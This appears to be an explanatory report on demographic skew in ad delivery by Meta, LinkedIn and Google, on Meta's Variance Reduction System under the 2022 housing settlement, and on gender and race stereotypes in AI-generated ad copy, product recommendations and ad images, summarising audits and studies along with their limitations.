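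Many places have no such records, so auditors may have to infer race from other information. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects an audit. In an illustration from the 2024 version of the paper, only 82.5% of the 15,000 people on one group's list belong to that group. Such errors can hide a skew. If an ad reaches 10% of Black users and 8% of white users, and 17.5% of each list belongs to the other group, the auditor will measure 9.65% and 8.35%, and the gap will shrink from 2 points to 1.3.

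### Predictions before anyone responds

Ali and colleagues studied the effect of ad content by running a bodybuilding ad and a cosmetics ad with the same budget and the same target audience, US adults of any gender. The people reached were over 75% men for the bodybuilding ad and over 90% women for the cosmetics ad.

They then removed the ads' content and added it back in stages. When the ads had only a link to a bodybuilding or cosmetics website, their audiences were 48% and 40% men, respectively. Adding text and a headline changed little. Adding the picture restored nearly all of the skew, and with the picture in place, the text and headline made no significant difference. On this evidence, the picture of a woman with the bread maker would have affected delivery more than the line about the school run, at least on Facebook in 2019.

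Two further experiments make it unlikely that these results reflect viewers' reactions, with the platform showing the bodybuilding picture to more men because men had clicked on it in the first few minutes. In one, the researchers swapped the pictures after the ads had run for six and a half hours. Within an hour the gender proportions of the ads' audiences had reversed, while men's and women's click rates showed no significant change.

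The other was the experiment with near-invisible pictures. The researchers took five pictures they expected to interest men and five they expected to interest women, and made a 98% transparent copy of each. They ran all twenty alongside five plain white squares, with the same text and link. They also sent some of the ads to themselves and confirmed that the transparent pictures appeared on screen as white squares. When the ads targeted all US users, the audiences were about 60% men for both the visible and near-invisible "male" pictures, and about 45% men for both versions of the "female" pictures. With the smaller phone-number audiences, the gap was only about four points, perhaps because the system had fewer people to choose from.

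The near-invisible and visible versions of the pictures reached similar audiences, so people's reactions to seeing them added little or nothing to the skew. This is strong evidence that the skew came from predictions made before anyone saw the ads, but the test covered only ten pictures on one platform. The method also depends on a quirk in how Facebook processed transparent images, which the company could remove.

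Ali and colleagues then tried more realistic ads. They targeted three ads for lists of the year's best albums at the same audience of Black and white voters. The people who saw the country music ad were 80% white, compared with 13% for hip-hop and 45% for a general list. The researchers accept that this could be the relevance system working as intended, if tastes differ that much. They also advertised eleven kinds of job, each with five different pictures. The lumber industry ads reached audiences that were over 90% men and over 70% white, while the janitor ads reached audiences that were over 65% women and over 75% Black. The pictures, text and links all differed between jobs, so any of them could have caused the skew. The researchers also warn that their result for lumber jobs may not hold for other lumber ads.

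### The person in the picture

In 2022, Kaplan and colleagues tested how changing only the person pictured in an ad affects who sees it. They used 100 stock photographs, balanced by race, gender and five age groups from child to elderly. Each photograph appeared in two copies of the same ad for a careers guide, one for each version of the reversed voter list.

Photographs of Black people reached audiences that were 73.8% Black on average, against 56.3% for photographs of white people. Photographs of elderly people reached audiences in which 80.5% were 45 or older, compared with 70.5% for photographs of adults below middle age.

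The pattern for gender was less simple. Photographs of women reached audiences that were only about half women. Pictures of older women went mainly to women (58% of the audience), but pictures of teenage women went mainly to men (women were 43% of the audience), and men aged 55 and over saw a disproportionate share of the pictures of younger women. Pictures of children went mostly to women. Advertisers therefore cannot safely assume that an ad will reach people who resemble the person pictured, or that a picture of a woman will reach mostly women. If the kitchenware company puts a young woman in its ad to appeal to women, the platform may show it disproportionately to older men.

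Stock photographs also differ in lighting, clothing and expression, so Kaplan and colleagues used an image model to generate faces in which they could change one demographic feature and keep the rest of the picture the same. The racial gap grew with these faces. Ads showing Black adults reached audiences that were 81% Black, while ads showing white adults reached audiences that were 50% Black. The researchers could therefore rule out clothing or background as the cause. When they put the faces into job ads, the skews were smaller but still statistically significant. They couldn't rule out viewers' reactions, since people could see the pictures and the ads ran for a full day.

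An advertiser can also leave the choice of picture to the platform. *Race Discrimination in Internet Advertising* (2024) tested photographs on Meta in versions with lighter or darker skin. One photograph had a cropped and an uncropped version for each skin tone. Each of these four versions received 25% of the money when Meta's budget optimisation was off, but when it was on, the two light-skinned versions together received 83%, and the uncropped light-skinned version alone received 66%.

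The software may have spent more on the light-skinned version because its likes were cheaper. With equal budgets, the uncropped light-skinned version cost 7.8 cents per like and the uncropped dark-skinned version 9.5 cents. That gap comes from 133 likes against 109, so it could easily be chance. Software that looks for the cheapest likes could still turn it into the split seen with optimisation on, when the light-skinned version received more than four times as much money as the dark-skinned one. These figures cover only one of the photographs and about $42 of spending in each condition, so they illustrate a mechanism but don't measure how common it is.

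### Employers and colleges with different histories

A platform could defend the skewed delivery of a job ad by arguing that the people who saw it were better qualified. In 2021 Imana and colleagues tested that defence with pairs of ads for jobs that needed similar qualifications. In each pair, one employer or industry had many more women than the other.

| Job | Employer or industry with fewer women | Employer or industry with more women |
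|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2% of drivers) | Instacart (over 50% of drivers) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff) | Netflix (35% of technical staff) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (17.9% in car dealerships) | Reeds Jewelers (62% in jewellery stores) |

The ads used neutral wording and pictured company logos or offices. If the platform considered only qualifications, the two ads in a pair should have had similar audiences. The auditors ran each pair three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn in February 2021. On Facebook, the ad for the employer or industry with more women reached a larger share of women in all nine runs, and every gap was statistically significant. On LinkedIn, eight of the nine runs showed no significant gap. The ninth gap was barely significant, and the auditors say it went in the opposite direction from what they had expected.

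The LinkedIn result is weaker than it looks. LinkedIn doesn't report gender to advertisers, so the auditors inferred it from location, using audiences of men from some North Carolina counties and women from others. LinkedIn also hides locations where only one or two people saw an ad, which left between 31% and 44% of views unclassified in the runs with a published breakdown. The samples for the sales jobs were also small, which makes a modest skew harder to detect, although a skew as large as Facebook's would probably still have shown up.

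The auditors first had Facebook look for people likely to act on the ad, for example by applying for the job. They then changed the campaign's goal to reach, which means showing the ad to as many people as possible. The gender gap narrowed for all three jobs but remained significant in seven of the nine runs. The advertiser's choice of goal therefore accounted for part of the skew, but the platform still produced a gap when it wasn't asked to find likely applicants.

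In 2024 Imana and colleagues applied the same idea to race and education. In US data, Black students made up 25% of enrolment at for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones. The auditors paired three for-profit colleges with three public ones that also offered part-time online degrees and mostly had similar admission rates. When the ads used neutral pictures of a campus or logo, the for-profit college's ad reached a higher share of Black users in all six tests, and the gap was significant in five. The gaps widened, in one case from 7 points to 11, when the auditors used pictures from the colleges' own advertising, which more often showed Black people at the for-profit colleges and white people at the public ones. Separate tests used three private colleges whose marketing or recruitment had previously drawn legal scrutiny. All three colleges' ads reached a higher share of Black users than the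 matching public college's ad, and two of the gaps were significant.

These pairs rule out targeting and differences in who is online as causes. They also make qualifications an unlikely explanation, particularly for the jobs. But Black users may know a for-profit college better, and click on its ad more often, because it has advertised to Black communities for years. The auditors tried to limit this effect by avoiding elite colleges and using an audience with no local tie to the schools, but they acknowledge that brand familiarity could still play a part. The cause matters less for their legal argument, because in a disparate impact case the platform has to justify an unequal outcome whatever caused it, but an advertiser that wants to change the outcome still needs to know the cause.

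### Which causes each design separates

All of these audits except Sweeney's kept the targeting neutral. Most varied another of the advertiser's choices, such as the budget, picture or employer. The table shows what these variations reveal about the other three causes.

| Experiment | Price competition | Prior prediction | Difference in response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest ads by name | Not separated | Not separated | Not separated |
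| Science-careers ad | Main explanation | Not isolated | Favoured women, so can't explain the skew |
| Same ad, different budgets | Demonstrated | Same ad throughout | Same ad throughout |
| Near-invisible pictures | Largely ruled out | Demonstrated | Ruled out for the pictures |
| Faces in pictures | Largely ruled out | Mixed with response | Mixed with prediction |
| Paired jobs and colleges | Largely ruled out | Mixed with response | Mixed with prediction |

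Paired tests largely, but not completely, rule out price as an explanation, because the two ads face the same rivals but may not be equally strong. Suppose it takes 20 cents to win a space on a woman's screen and 16 cents on a man's. A bread maker ad with an attractive photograph scores 22 cents for everybody and wins both spaces. The same ad with a dull photograph scores 18 cents for everybody and wins only the man's. The two ads' audiences then differ by gender, even though the platform predicted no difference between men and women.

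This can't account for the largest results. Differences in budget moved men's share by about ten points, while the bodybuilding and cosmetics ads differed by more than sixty. It is also hard to see how a general difference in quality would send pictures of Black people to Black users and pictures of older people to older users. It may still have contributed to gaps of 4 to 15 points, such as those between the near-invisible pictures. The software must have read the pictures to treat them differently, but it might have rated some as better ads overall without linking them to men or women.

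Some of this evidence may also be out of date. The arrest ads appeared in 2012. Facebook's job ads date from 2019 and 2021, before Meta introduced a system in 2023 to correct the audiences of housing ads, which it later extended to job and credit ads. The college ads ran between April 2023 and April 2024, in a category that Meta's system doesn't cover. LinkedIn may have changed its delivery system since 2021. Corpus and Koenecke found that a state agency's Google Search ads from 2024 went disproportionately to men, which extends the evidence beyond Meta but doesn't isolate a cause.

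### The records that would show how much each cause contributes

An outside auditor could get closer to an answer by combining the existing designs. The auditor could run the bread maker ad with a visible and a near-invisible version of the same picture, each at $5 and at $50 a day, with the same target audience. If the two versions reached similar audiences, people's reactions to the picture would be adding little to the skew. If the skew changed as the budget rose, price would be part of the cause. Any difference in audience between the near-invisible picture and a plain white square at the higher budget would be the best available estimate of the effect of the platform's predictions before anyone sees the ad.

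That experiment still wouldn't show whether the prediction was accurate. To test that, the platform would have to show the ad to a random sample of eligible people, however likely it thought they were to respond. Ali and colleagues suggest random delivery as a possible remedy for some kinds of ad, but it would also provide this test. Suppose 1% of the women in the sample bought a bread maker and 0.8% of the men did, while the platform had predicted 1% and 0.5%. Men would have been 20% less likely than women to buy one, but the platform would have predicted 50%. This would be stereotype amplification in the strict sense, which none of these audits measured.

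The platform's auction records would supply the rest. For each auction, an investigator would need the bid the platform placed, the estimated action rate, the quality score, the best rival's score and the user's demographic group. The investigator could then simulate the auctions with one cause removed at a time, for example by giving men and women the same rival prices or by replacing the estimated action rates with the response rates from the random sample.

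Even then, the share of the skew attributed to each cause would depend partly on the order of the calculation. Suppose an ad for a cordless drill has a skew of 20 points towards men. Equal prices would reduce it to 12 points, accurate predictions to 10, and both together to 5. The remaining 5 points reflect a real difference in response. Price accounts for 8 points if the investigator equalises prices first, but only 5 if they correct the predictions first. Averaging the two orders attributes 6.5 points to price, 8.5 to inaccurate prediction and 5 to response. This is a reasonable convention, but a platform and its critics could each prefer the order that suits them.

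Outsiders can't see auction records, and the audits they can run are expensive. Imana and colleagues spent nearly $5,000 and several months on their 2021 audit, and they cite a study of political ads that cost up to $13,000. They recommend cheaper ads for auditors and more detailed delivery reports. To protect users, the reports could use differential privacy, which adds a controlled amount of random noise so that no individual's data stands out. With better reports, auditors could measure a skew more accurately and cheaply, but without the auction scores they couldn't tell how much each cause contributed to it.

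## Attempts to correct skewed ad delivery, and who pays for them

A platform can correct skewed ad delivery even when nobody knows how much each cause contributed to it. Meta agreed to do this for housing ads in the United States as part of a legal settlement, and outside researchers have since tested the result.

### The 2022 settlement

The US government sued Meta on 21 June 2022, and a court approved a settlement six days later. The complaint alleged that Meta's housing ads discriminated by race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status and national origin, in breach of the Fair Housing Act (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*). Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the Act then allowed. It also stopped using a tool that sent housing ads to people who resembled other users, and agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System.

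The two sides agreed on numerical targets the following January. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, the consultancy Guidehouse would check Meta's compliance as an outside reviewer, and the court would oversee the agreement until 27 June 2026. The complaint listed seven characteristics, but the targets cover only sex and estimated race.

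### How the Variance Reduction System works

The system compares two shares for each group. The eligible ratio is the benchmark, which weights people by how many ads they see:

eligible ratio = ad impressions that the group's eligible members received in 30 days ÷ ad impressions that all eligible users received in 30 days

The delivery ratio describes the audience of the ad itself:

delivery ratio = this ad's impressions shown to the group ÷ all of this ad's impressions

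Meta measures the gap between them in the way already shown for age groups, and calls it variance, though it isn't the variance of ordinary statistics:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

In an example from Imana and colleagues' 2025 evaluation of the system, men and women each have an eligible ratio of 0.5, but men receive 40% of the ad's impressions and women 60%. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so a tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men to eliminate it. Meta takes gender from users' profiles and leaves out people whose gender it doesn't know. It estimates race from surname and postcode, using four categories: African American, Hispanic, white and other.

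The settlement requires only a set share of housing ads to meet a limit in each four-month reporting period.

| Limit on variance | Ads with 300+ impressions | Ads with 1,000+ impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 56.8% | 61.0% |

Two ads can both meet these limits and still differ by as much as the gaps that paired-ad tests detect. If the eligible audience is half women, an ad whose audience is 45% women and another whose audience is 55% women both have a variance of 5%. Both would pass the stricter limit, but an auditor comparing them would find a 10-point difference.

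Meta moves an ad towards its benchmark by multiplying the bid. Suppose the system applied to the bread maker ad, which has a bid of $20, and a man has an estimated 0.8% chance of buying. The ad's score for him was 18 cents, too low to beat a rival at 20. If men are under-represented and the system raises the bid by 20%, the score becomes $24 × 0.8% + 2 = 21.2 cents, and he sees the ad. If the winner pays just enough to beat the rival, the advertiser in this example pays 18 cents for a space that was worth only 16 cents at its own bid.

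A machine-learning model decides whether to raise or lower the bid. It receives the latest variance and a numerical summary of the person who might see the ad, but not that person's race or gender. Leaving these out may matter more legally than in practice. Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fairness in Online Ad Delivery* that if the system achieves its goal, the outcome is the same as if it had used those characteristics directly.

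### Testing the system from outside

Imana and colleagues ran the same ad twice, once with the system and once without. They couldn't do this with real housing ads, because Meta requires advertisers to label them and may reject those that aren't labelled. So they took six ads for other things (a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services) and labelled one copy of each as housing, which switches the system on. Each copy had a budget of $20 over 24 hours and targeted a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters, balanced by race and sex. Combining the six ads with three sets of voters and two characteristics gave 36 pairs.

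In all 18 race tests, variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. With the system, it was below 5% in 15 of them. The gender tests are less informative because variance was already below 5% in 15 of 18 without correction.

The auditors had no access to Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them by averaging the delivery of the ads that had the system switched on. This weakens the test, because an ad will tend to look accurate when compared with the average of similar ads. But the estimates were almost identical to the make-up of the accounts that Meta had matched to the auditors' lists. The two copies of each ad also went to different people, so that they wouldn't compete with each other, and may therefore have competed against different ads. Neither problem could plausibly produce the same result in all 18 race tests.

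The correction was much weaker for job and credit ads, to which Meta had extended the system voluntarily. The auditors ran the hair product ad under each label, with three audiences for each. When the ad was labelled as housing, its audience was 43–44% Black. When it was labelled as a job or credit ad, its audience was 55–60% Black, not far below the 60–65% with no correction. The test used only one ad, for a product unrelated to jobs or loans. Still, Meta has said that all three categories use the same framework, and the settlement requires it to meet targets only for housing. Imana and colleagues want Meta to publish its targets for the other two.

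### Fewer people reached for the same money

Across the 36 pairs, switching the system on reduced the average number of people an ad reached by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching a thousand people by 12.0%. A landlord whose budget used to reach 10,000 people would now reach about 9,000 and couldn't tell why, because Meta doesn't report the bid adjustments or their cost.

The people the correction is supposed to help can lose out too. Imana and colleagues ran six tests of the hair product ad. In four, the ad reached fewer people in both of the groups being compared, either Black and white users or men and women. In a fifth, it reached many fewer people in one group without a matching gain in the other. Philosophers and lawyers call this levelling down, meaning that groups become more equal because the better-served group gets less and nobody gets more.

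The settlement permits this because it limits the gap between shares but sets no minimum number of impressions. If an apartment ad has 600 impressions among men and 400 among women, Meta could correct the skew by moving 100 from men to women or by dropping 200 of the men's. Both leave a variance of zero against an equal benchmark, but only the first shows the ad to more women.

### What the settlement counts

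Imana and colleagues also object that the targets are based on impressions rather than people, and they recommend measuring reach, the number of different people who see an ad. If an ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, the impressions split evenly and the variance is zero. Such an extreme case is unlikely, but a milder version is plausible, since the cheapest way to get more impressions among women may be to show the ad again to women who use Facebook a lot.

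Another weakness is that an ad with 1,000 impressions counts as much towards the targets as an ad with a million, and Meta can choose which ads make up the permitted shortfall. To estimate how much this could matter, Imana and colleagues used nearly 33,000 US political ads from 2024, which had 1.3 billion impressions in total. Under the 10% limit for race, 19% of ads may miss the target. A random 19% would account for 19% of impressions, but the largest 19% would account for 78.9%. The researchers present this as a hypothetical and have no evidence that Meta favours small ads. They suggest separate targets for large and small campaigns, which would close this gap.

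Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, a guide for lawyers and enforcement agencies drawn from the same research, adds that Meta's system does not account for combinations of characteristics because it calculates variance for race and gender separately. If an audience were half Black and half white, and half men and half women, an ad shown only to equal numbers of Black men and white women would have zero variance for both race and gender, even though no Black women saw it. Ebadolahi also wants the system to cover education, insurance and health care, and to consider which ads people say they want.

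The reviewer, Guidehouse, can't settle these points. Meta proposed the firm, subject to the Justice Department's consent, and pays it. The settlement obliges Meta to supply the information needed to verify compliance, but according to Imana and colleagues, Guidehouse mostly recalculates variance from totals that Meta provides. It runs no test ads and receives no cost data. Meta also adds random noise to the totals to protect users' privacy, so it could attribute any discrepancy with an auditor's figures to that noise.

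Court oversight was due to end in June 2026, and it is unclear whether Meta still uses the system. The U.S. Department of Justice last updated its case page in January 2025, and the latest reviewer's report listed there is from December 2024. Corpus and Koenecke describe the system as operating, but their paper appeared the same month oversight was due to end. Neither Meta nor the department appears to have announced what happened next. The settlement never required the system for job and credit ads.

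### Splitting the budget by group

A simple alternative is to divide an ad's budget between groups and run a separate campaign for each. Imana and colleagues split $20 into four campaigns of $5, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared them with one $20 campaign under Meta's system. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in every group, so each person cost less to reach.

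That experiment compared splitting with Meta's correction, not with leaving the ad alone, so it doesn't show that splitting adds no cost. Equal spending also doesn't produce equal delivery when prices differ. Suppose the kitchenware company has $1,000 and pays 24 cents to show its ad to a woman and 16 cents to show it to a man. Splitting the money equally buys 2,083 impressions among women and 3,125 among men, an audience that is 60% men. To reach both equally, the company would have to spend $600 on women and $400 on men, which would buy 2,500 impressions for each group.

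Corpus and Koenecke tried splitting on a real campaign, the state agency's Google Search ads for small businesses. From April to November 2024, the agency had run one version that bid for clicks and another that bid for conversions, meaning a further click on the agency's website. Google labels each user as male, female or unknown. The unknown group is a problem for an advertiser who wants equality, because Google doesn't let advertisers target it alone, and separate campaigns for men and women would both exclude it. Earlier research suggests that people without a label are more likely to be poor or non-binary, and a public agency would particularly want to reach them.

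The researchers therefore ran separate campaigns for women and men side by side for six weeks in early 2025, alternating which one also included users of unknown gender. The table gives men's share among users with a known gender label. The agency aimed for 50%.

| Targeting | Spending, clicks campaign | Impressions, clicks campaign | Impressions, conversions campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 56.3% | 55.0% | 48.6% |
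| One gender only | 49.9% | 52.2% | 52.6% |
| One gender plus unknown users | 53.2% | 54.7% | 49.4% |

Targeting one gender at a time equalised spending in the clicks campaign but not impressions, because women cost more to reach. In the conversions campaign, which had shown no consistent skew, it pushed the audience towards men. Adding users of unknown gender barely changed the clicks campaign's audience, and the move from 55.0% to 54.7% is well within the margin of error. Corpus and Koenecke estimate that at the original campaign's scale it would mean about 400 more women, compared with more than 4,000 under single-gender targeting. Including them did cost less than single-gender targeting, with a much smaller difference in price between men and women.

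Both kinds of splitting cost more per impression than not splitting the audience. The comparison is rough because the original campaign ran from spring to autumn and the split one ran in winter, when prices and searches may differ. But it supports the general marketing finding that narrower targeting costs more. It also qualifies the laboratory result, since splitting may be cheaper than Meta's system but still more expensive than making no correction.

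The companies and agencies with the strongest legal reasons to split their ad budgets by gender mostly can't, because platforms bar US advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by gender, to prevent exclusion. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could split the budgets for them, using the same estimates of race and gender that it already uses to measure variance. The kitchenware company faces no such restriction and could split its bread maker budget if it were willing to pay to reach more men.

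### When groups respond differently

Economists object that equal delivery wastes impressions on people who don't want the ad. Baumann and colleagues estimated this waste with a simulation. Their simulated platform shows an ad whenever the expected income from a click is higher than the value of showing something else. If a click earns $1 and the next-best ad is worth 3 cents, anyone with more than a 3% chance of clicking sees the ad. They set men's average click rate at 4.8% and lowered women's as far as 0.5%.

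When the click rates of men and women differed most, requiring the platform to show the ad to the same share of each cost it 4% of its income from the auctions in which the ad competed. Other definitions of fairness cost it almost nothing. Equality of opportunity requires the platform to show the ad to the same share of the men and the women who would click on it. Predictive parity requires the men and women who see the ad to click at the same rate, and it reduced income by about 0.01% because the platform was already close to meeting it.

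The cost therefore depends heavily on which kind of equality a regulator requires, and the settlement requires the expensive kind. One reason to accept the higher cost is that the cheaper definitions take people's present interests as given. Where past injustice has shaped those interests, as it may have for women and physics careers, a platform can satisfy both definitions while showing women very few of the ads. The simulation also assumes that the platform predicts every click rate perfectly. If its forecasts understate women's interest, as auditors suspect, some of the apparent cost of equal delivery would come from forecasting error, and correcting it could raise the platform's income.

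The simulation also reproduced levelling down. In this version, men and women were equally likely to click, but rival advertisers paid more for women. A click was worth 20 cents, and the next-best ad was worth 3 cents for a man and progressively more for a woman. When equality was required and the price difference was large, the platform showed the ad to fewer men. Once the rival ad for a woman was worth about 35 cents, the platform's best choice was to show the job or housing ad to nobody.

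Baumann and colleagues then reran their tests with total impressions fixed at the level they would have reached without a fairness rule. More women and fewer men saw the ad, and the platform bore the loss. A real platform could still raise its prices to recover the money, so they argue that regulators must also watch who ends up paying. Imana and colleagues similarly propose that Meta either keep impressions from falling or change how its auction sets prices so that the company shares the cost.

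### Job ads in Europe

European regulators have dealt with the problem through complaints about job ads. Global Witness, a campaigning organisation, placed job ads on Facebook in Britain, the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland and South Africa and published the results in 2023. HRD's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm* reports that 91% of the people who saw Global Witness's ads for mechanics were men. Ads for preschool teachers went mainly to women. These tests show a large skew but don't isolate its cause, because men and women may also respond differently to ads for different jobs.

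The women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann and Global Witness took test results on Meta's ad delivery to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which ruled on 18 February 2025. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented them, the institute held that the tests created a presumption of indirect discrimination, which Meta had to rebut and did not. It also held that Meta must investigate how far its algorithm stereotypes people and neutralise the effect.

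According to Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*, France's Défenseur des droits recommended on 10 October 2025 that Meta's Irish and French companies change the system, and gave them three months. Meta rejected the Défenseur's finding.

Neither decision binds Meta as the US settlement did. The Dutch institute issues opinions, and the French body made a recommendation, so neither can fine the company or order it to change its software. The complainants could take the findings to court, where a judge might give them weight. There is no public sign that Meta changed its job ads in either country by the French deadline.

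The Dutch institute described a duty to monitor the audience and counteract the skew, and the system Meta built for American housing ads does something close to that. Switching that system on for Dutch job ads might not be enough, because it left most of the skew in place when Imana and colleagues labelled an ad as a job ad in the United States.

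## Stereotypes in AI-written ads, images and product suggestions

Correcting the delivery of an ad doesn't change its words or pictures. If a model writes about the school run whenever the customer is a woman, showing the ad equally to men and women doesn't remove the stereotype. Researchers have therefore tested the models, mostly with counterfactual prompt tests, which give a model the same request with only the demographic detail changed. These tests can show that a model treats groups differently, but researchers need a benchmark to show that it exaggerates the differences between them. The benchmark can be how real customers differ, or at least how human marketers portray them, and only some of the studies have one.

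### Ad copy and product descriptions

In *Understanding Gender Bias in AI-Generated Product Descriptions*, Kelly, Tahaei and colleagues (2025) analysed descriptions from listings on the online marketplace eBay, 50,000 written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 50,000 by eBay's own e-commerce model. Phrases that assumed a normal body size, such as "fits most men" or "regular-sized women", appeared in 10.1% of GPT-3.5's clothing descriptions and 14.3% of the eBay model's. These figures combine men's and women's clothes, so they don't show whether such phrases were more common for one sex.

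Calls to action such as "order today" appeared in 27.0% of GPT-3.5's descriptions of men's products and 21.5% of its descriptions of women's products. The gap was smaller for the eBay model, at 24.2% and 21.3%. Neither gap is likely to be due to chance, but men's and women's departments stock different products, and a model may simply use more calls to action for boots than for blouses.

Kelly and colleagues took 50 products, changed only the gender in the listing, and generated 500 descriptions for each pair. After they masked the gendered words, a simple program could still identify the intended gender more than 90% of the time. For the same pair of children's jeans, "toughest" and "adventure" pointed to a boy, while "silhouette" and "flattering" pointed to a girl. Descriptions of sunglasses mentioned hiking for men and errands for women. The 50 products came from descriptions that expert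 reviewers had already criticised, so the typical product may show less gender difference. The program's accuracy also measures how consistent the differences are, not how large. It could score 100% if a model added "flattering" to every girls' description and otherwise wrote the same text.

When a listing gave no gender, the models rarely added one. Kelly and colleagues found only 43 cases from GPT-3.5 and 45 from the eBay model, including microwaves for women and beer signs for men. Many of the 50,000 listings did state a gender, so the true rate is somewhat higher than these counts suggest, but it is probably still low. On this evidence, a bread maker listing that names no customer would usually stay neutral, and the stereotype appears when somebody tells the model that the customer is a woman.

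Islam (2026), in *Who Gets Which Message?*, had GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large write messages promoting clean energy or fossil fuels to men and women in four age groups. The prompts for 48 messages gave only the audience and the position to promote, while the prompts for another 1,320 also named a US region and a theme such as patriotism. In the larger set, all three models used more words of certainty ("will", "must") and fewer hedges ("might", "could") for men than for women. Islam's index of forcefulness, which combines certainty, strong verbs and commands, was higher for men with GPT-4o (0.56 against 0.33) and Llama (0.12 against −0.01). Mistral's gap was small enough to be chance.

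By contrast, all three models gave women slightly more commands, though only Mistral's gap was statistically significant. Taken with the eBay result, these findings don't consistently show which sex gets the more forceful sales pitch. The index is also imprecise. In Islam's published examples, it appears to count the noun "storms" as a strong verb and the question "Shall we?" as a sign of certainty.

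Islam concludes that context amplifies the differences, but the evidence for this is thin. The 48 messages without context were too few for the forcefulness index, so the gap with context can't be compared with the gap without it. The study also has no messages by human writers and no data on what men and women find persuasive. It shows that the models write differently for different groups, but it can't show that they exaggerate the differences.

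A study of AI-written slogans for financial products has the same limitation. Researchers asked ChatGPT for 1,700 slogans aimed at 17 groups, defined by gender, marital status, age, income and education, and compared their themes with those of slogans for a general audience. Slogans for women, young people, people on low incomes and people with less education differed most from the general ones. Because the benchmark was ChatGPT's own output, the result suggests whom it treats as the ordinary customer, but doesn't show whether women want different messages about savings accounts.

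### Suggesting products and guessing who bought them

The evidence on product suggestions has the same gap. In *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models*, Xu, Potka and Thomo (2026) asked GPT-4o to recommend ten products for people of five racial groups and three genders, and collected 225 lists. The lists for Black people were distinguished by hair, oil and lotion; those for Asian people by rice, tea and face masks; and those for White people by headphones, smartwatches and reusable bottles.

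The prompt made such differences likely, because it told the model to explain why the named person would need each product. A model given only a person's race must either invent a racial reason or ignore the instruction. Some reasons may be sound, since shops do sell hair products designed for Black customers. Without purchase data, nobody can tell which suggestions exaggerate a real preference. The results by gender are even harder to use, because the paper's table and text disagree. The table lists distinctive words for men, such as "shaver" and "speaker", and none for women, while the text has the reverse, with a different set of words.

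In *The LLM Wears Prada*, Luca, Beneduce and colleagues (2025) gave five models (Gemma 3, Llama 3.3, QwQ, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) the Amazon purchase histories of 1,781 women and 1,668 men in the United States, with an average of 272 items each, and asked whether each buyer was male or female. The models scored between 0.67 and 0.70, where 1 is perfect and random guessing would give about 0.5.

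Gemma's guesses linked purchases to gender more strongly than the real data did. The odds of having bought a bra were about five times as high for women in the sample as for men. When people were grouped by Gemma's gender labels instead, the ratio was about eleven. This amplification can occur without prejudice, because any system that must choose one label per person will tend to exaggerate patterns, even if it has the exact percentages. A model that describes a woman every time it is asked for a bread maker buyer exaggerates in the same way.

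That excuse doesn't apply when the models guess in the wrong direction. Women in the sample were more likely than men to have bought DVD players and vehicle lift kits, which raise a car's suspension, but the models linked both to men. They linked medical supplies to women, although men bought more of them. Some of the sample's own patterns are also doubtful. Women's odds of having bought a lift kit were almost ten times men's, which is hard to believe of American drivers in general. The researchers tested a great many categories and kept any with at least 33 entries, so a few of the "real" patterns are probably due to chance, though the bra result is more reliable than the lift kit result.

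Gemma also linked ready-made dough, cooktops and dinnerware to women. If the kitchenware company used Gemma to sort customers whose sex it didn't know, the results would tend to confirm the stereotype that bakers are women.

### People in generated ads

In *The Face of Persuasion*, Aghazadeh and Kovashka (2025) directly compare AI-generated ad images with ads made by people. They took annotators' summaries of real ads' messages, written in the form "I should do this because of that", and gave them to three image models, DALL·E 3, Flux and AuraFlow. They then used face-analysis software to estimate the race and sex of the people in the generated images. They also ran AuraFlow with longer prompts that the language model Llama 3 had written from the same summaries.

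| Source of the ads | White people | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Real ads | 73% | 64% |
| Flux | 56% | 59% |
| DALL·E 3 | 60% | 75% |
| AuraFlow | 70% | 84% |
| AuraFlow with Llama 3's prompts | 43% | 62% |

All four methods showed a smaller share of White people than the real ads did. The real ads had more men than women, and DALL·E 3 and AuraFlow widened this gap while the other two methods narrowed it slightly. The direction of the change varied by topic. Generated car ads strengthened a stereotype, with men making up between 70% and 100% of the people, compared with half in the real ads. But DALL·E 3 reversed a stereotype in beauty ads by raising men's share from 35% to 58%. The topic figures are rough because several topics contain so few people that a model's figure is exactly 0% or 100%, and the software will have misjudged some faces.

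Aghazadeh and Kovashka also tested models as judges of ads, which a marketing team might use when it has too many versions to test on people. They had one model create an ad and then change only the race of the person in it, producing six versions. Other models compared the versions in pairs and picked the more persuasive one. A judge that ignored race would give each version 16.7% of its picks. The White version got 27.4% of GPT-4o's picks, 22.0% of the Qwen model's and 18.5% of InternVL's.

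This looks like racial preference, but image editing could also explain it. The editing instruction was to replace "the white person", so the White version was the original picture and the other five were edits. A model that penalised small editing flaws would also favour the White version. When GPT-4o read only descriptions of the ads, it picked the White version least often, at 11.4%. That fits the editing explanation, but it could also mean that the model's makers had worked harder on bias in text than in images. The published figures for the descriptions add up to well under 100%, so they are weak evidence.

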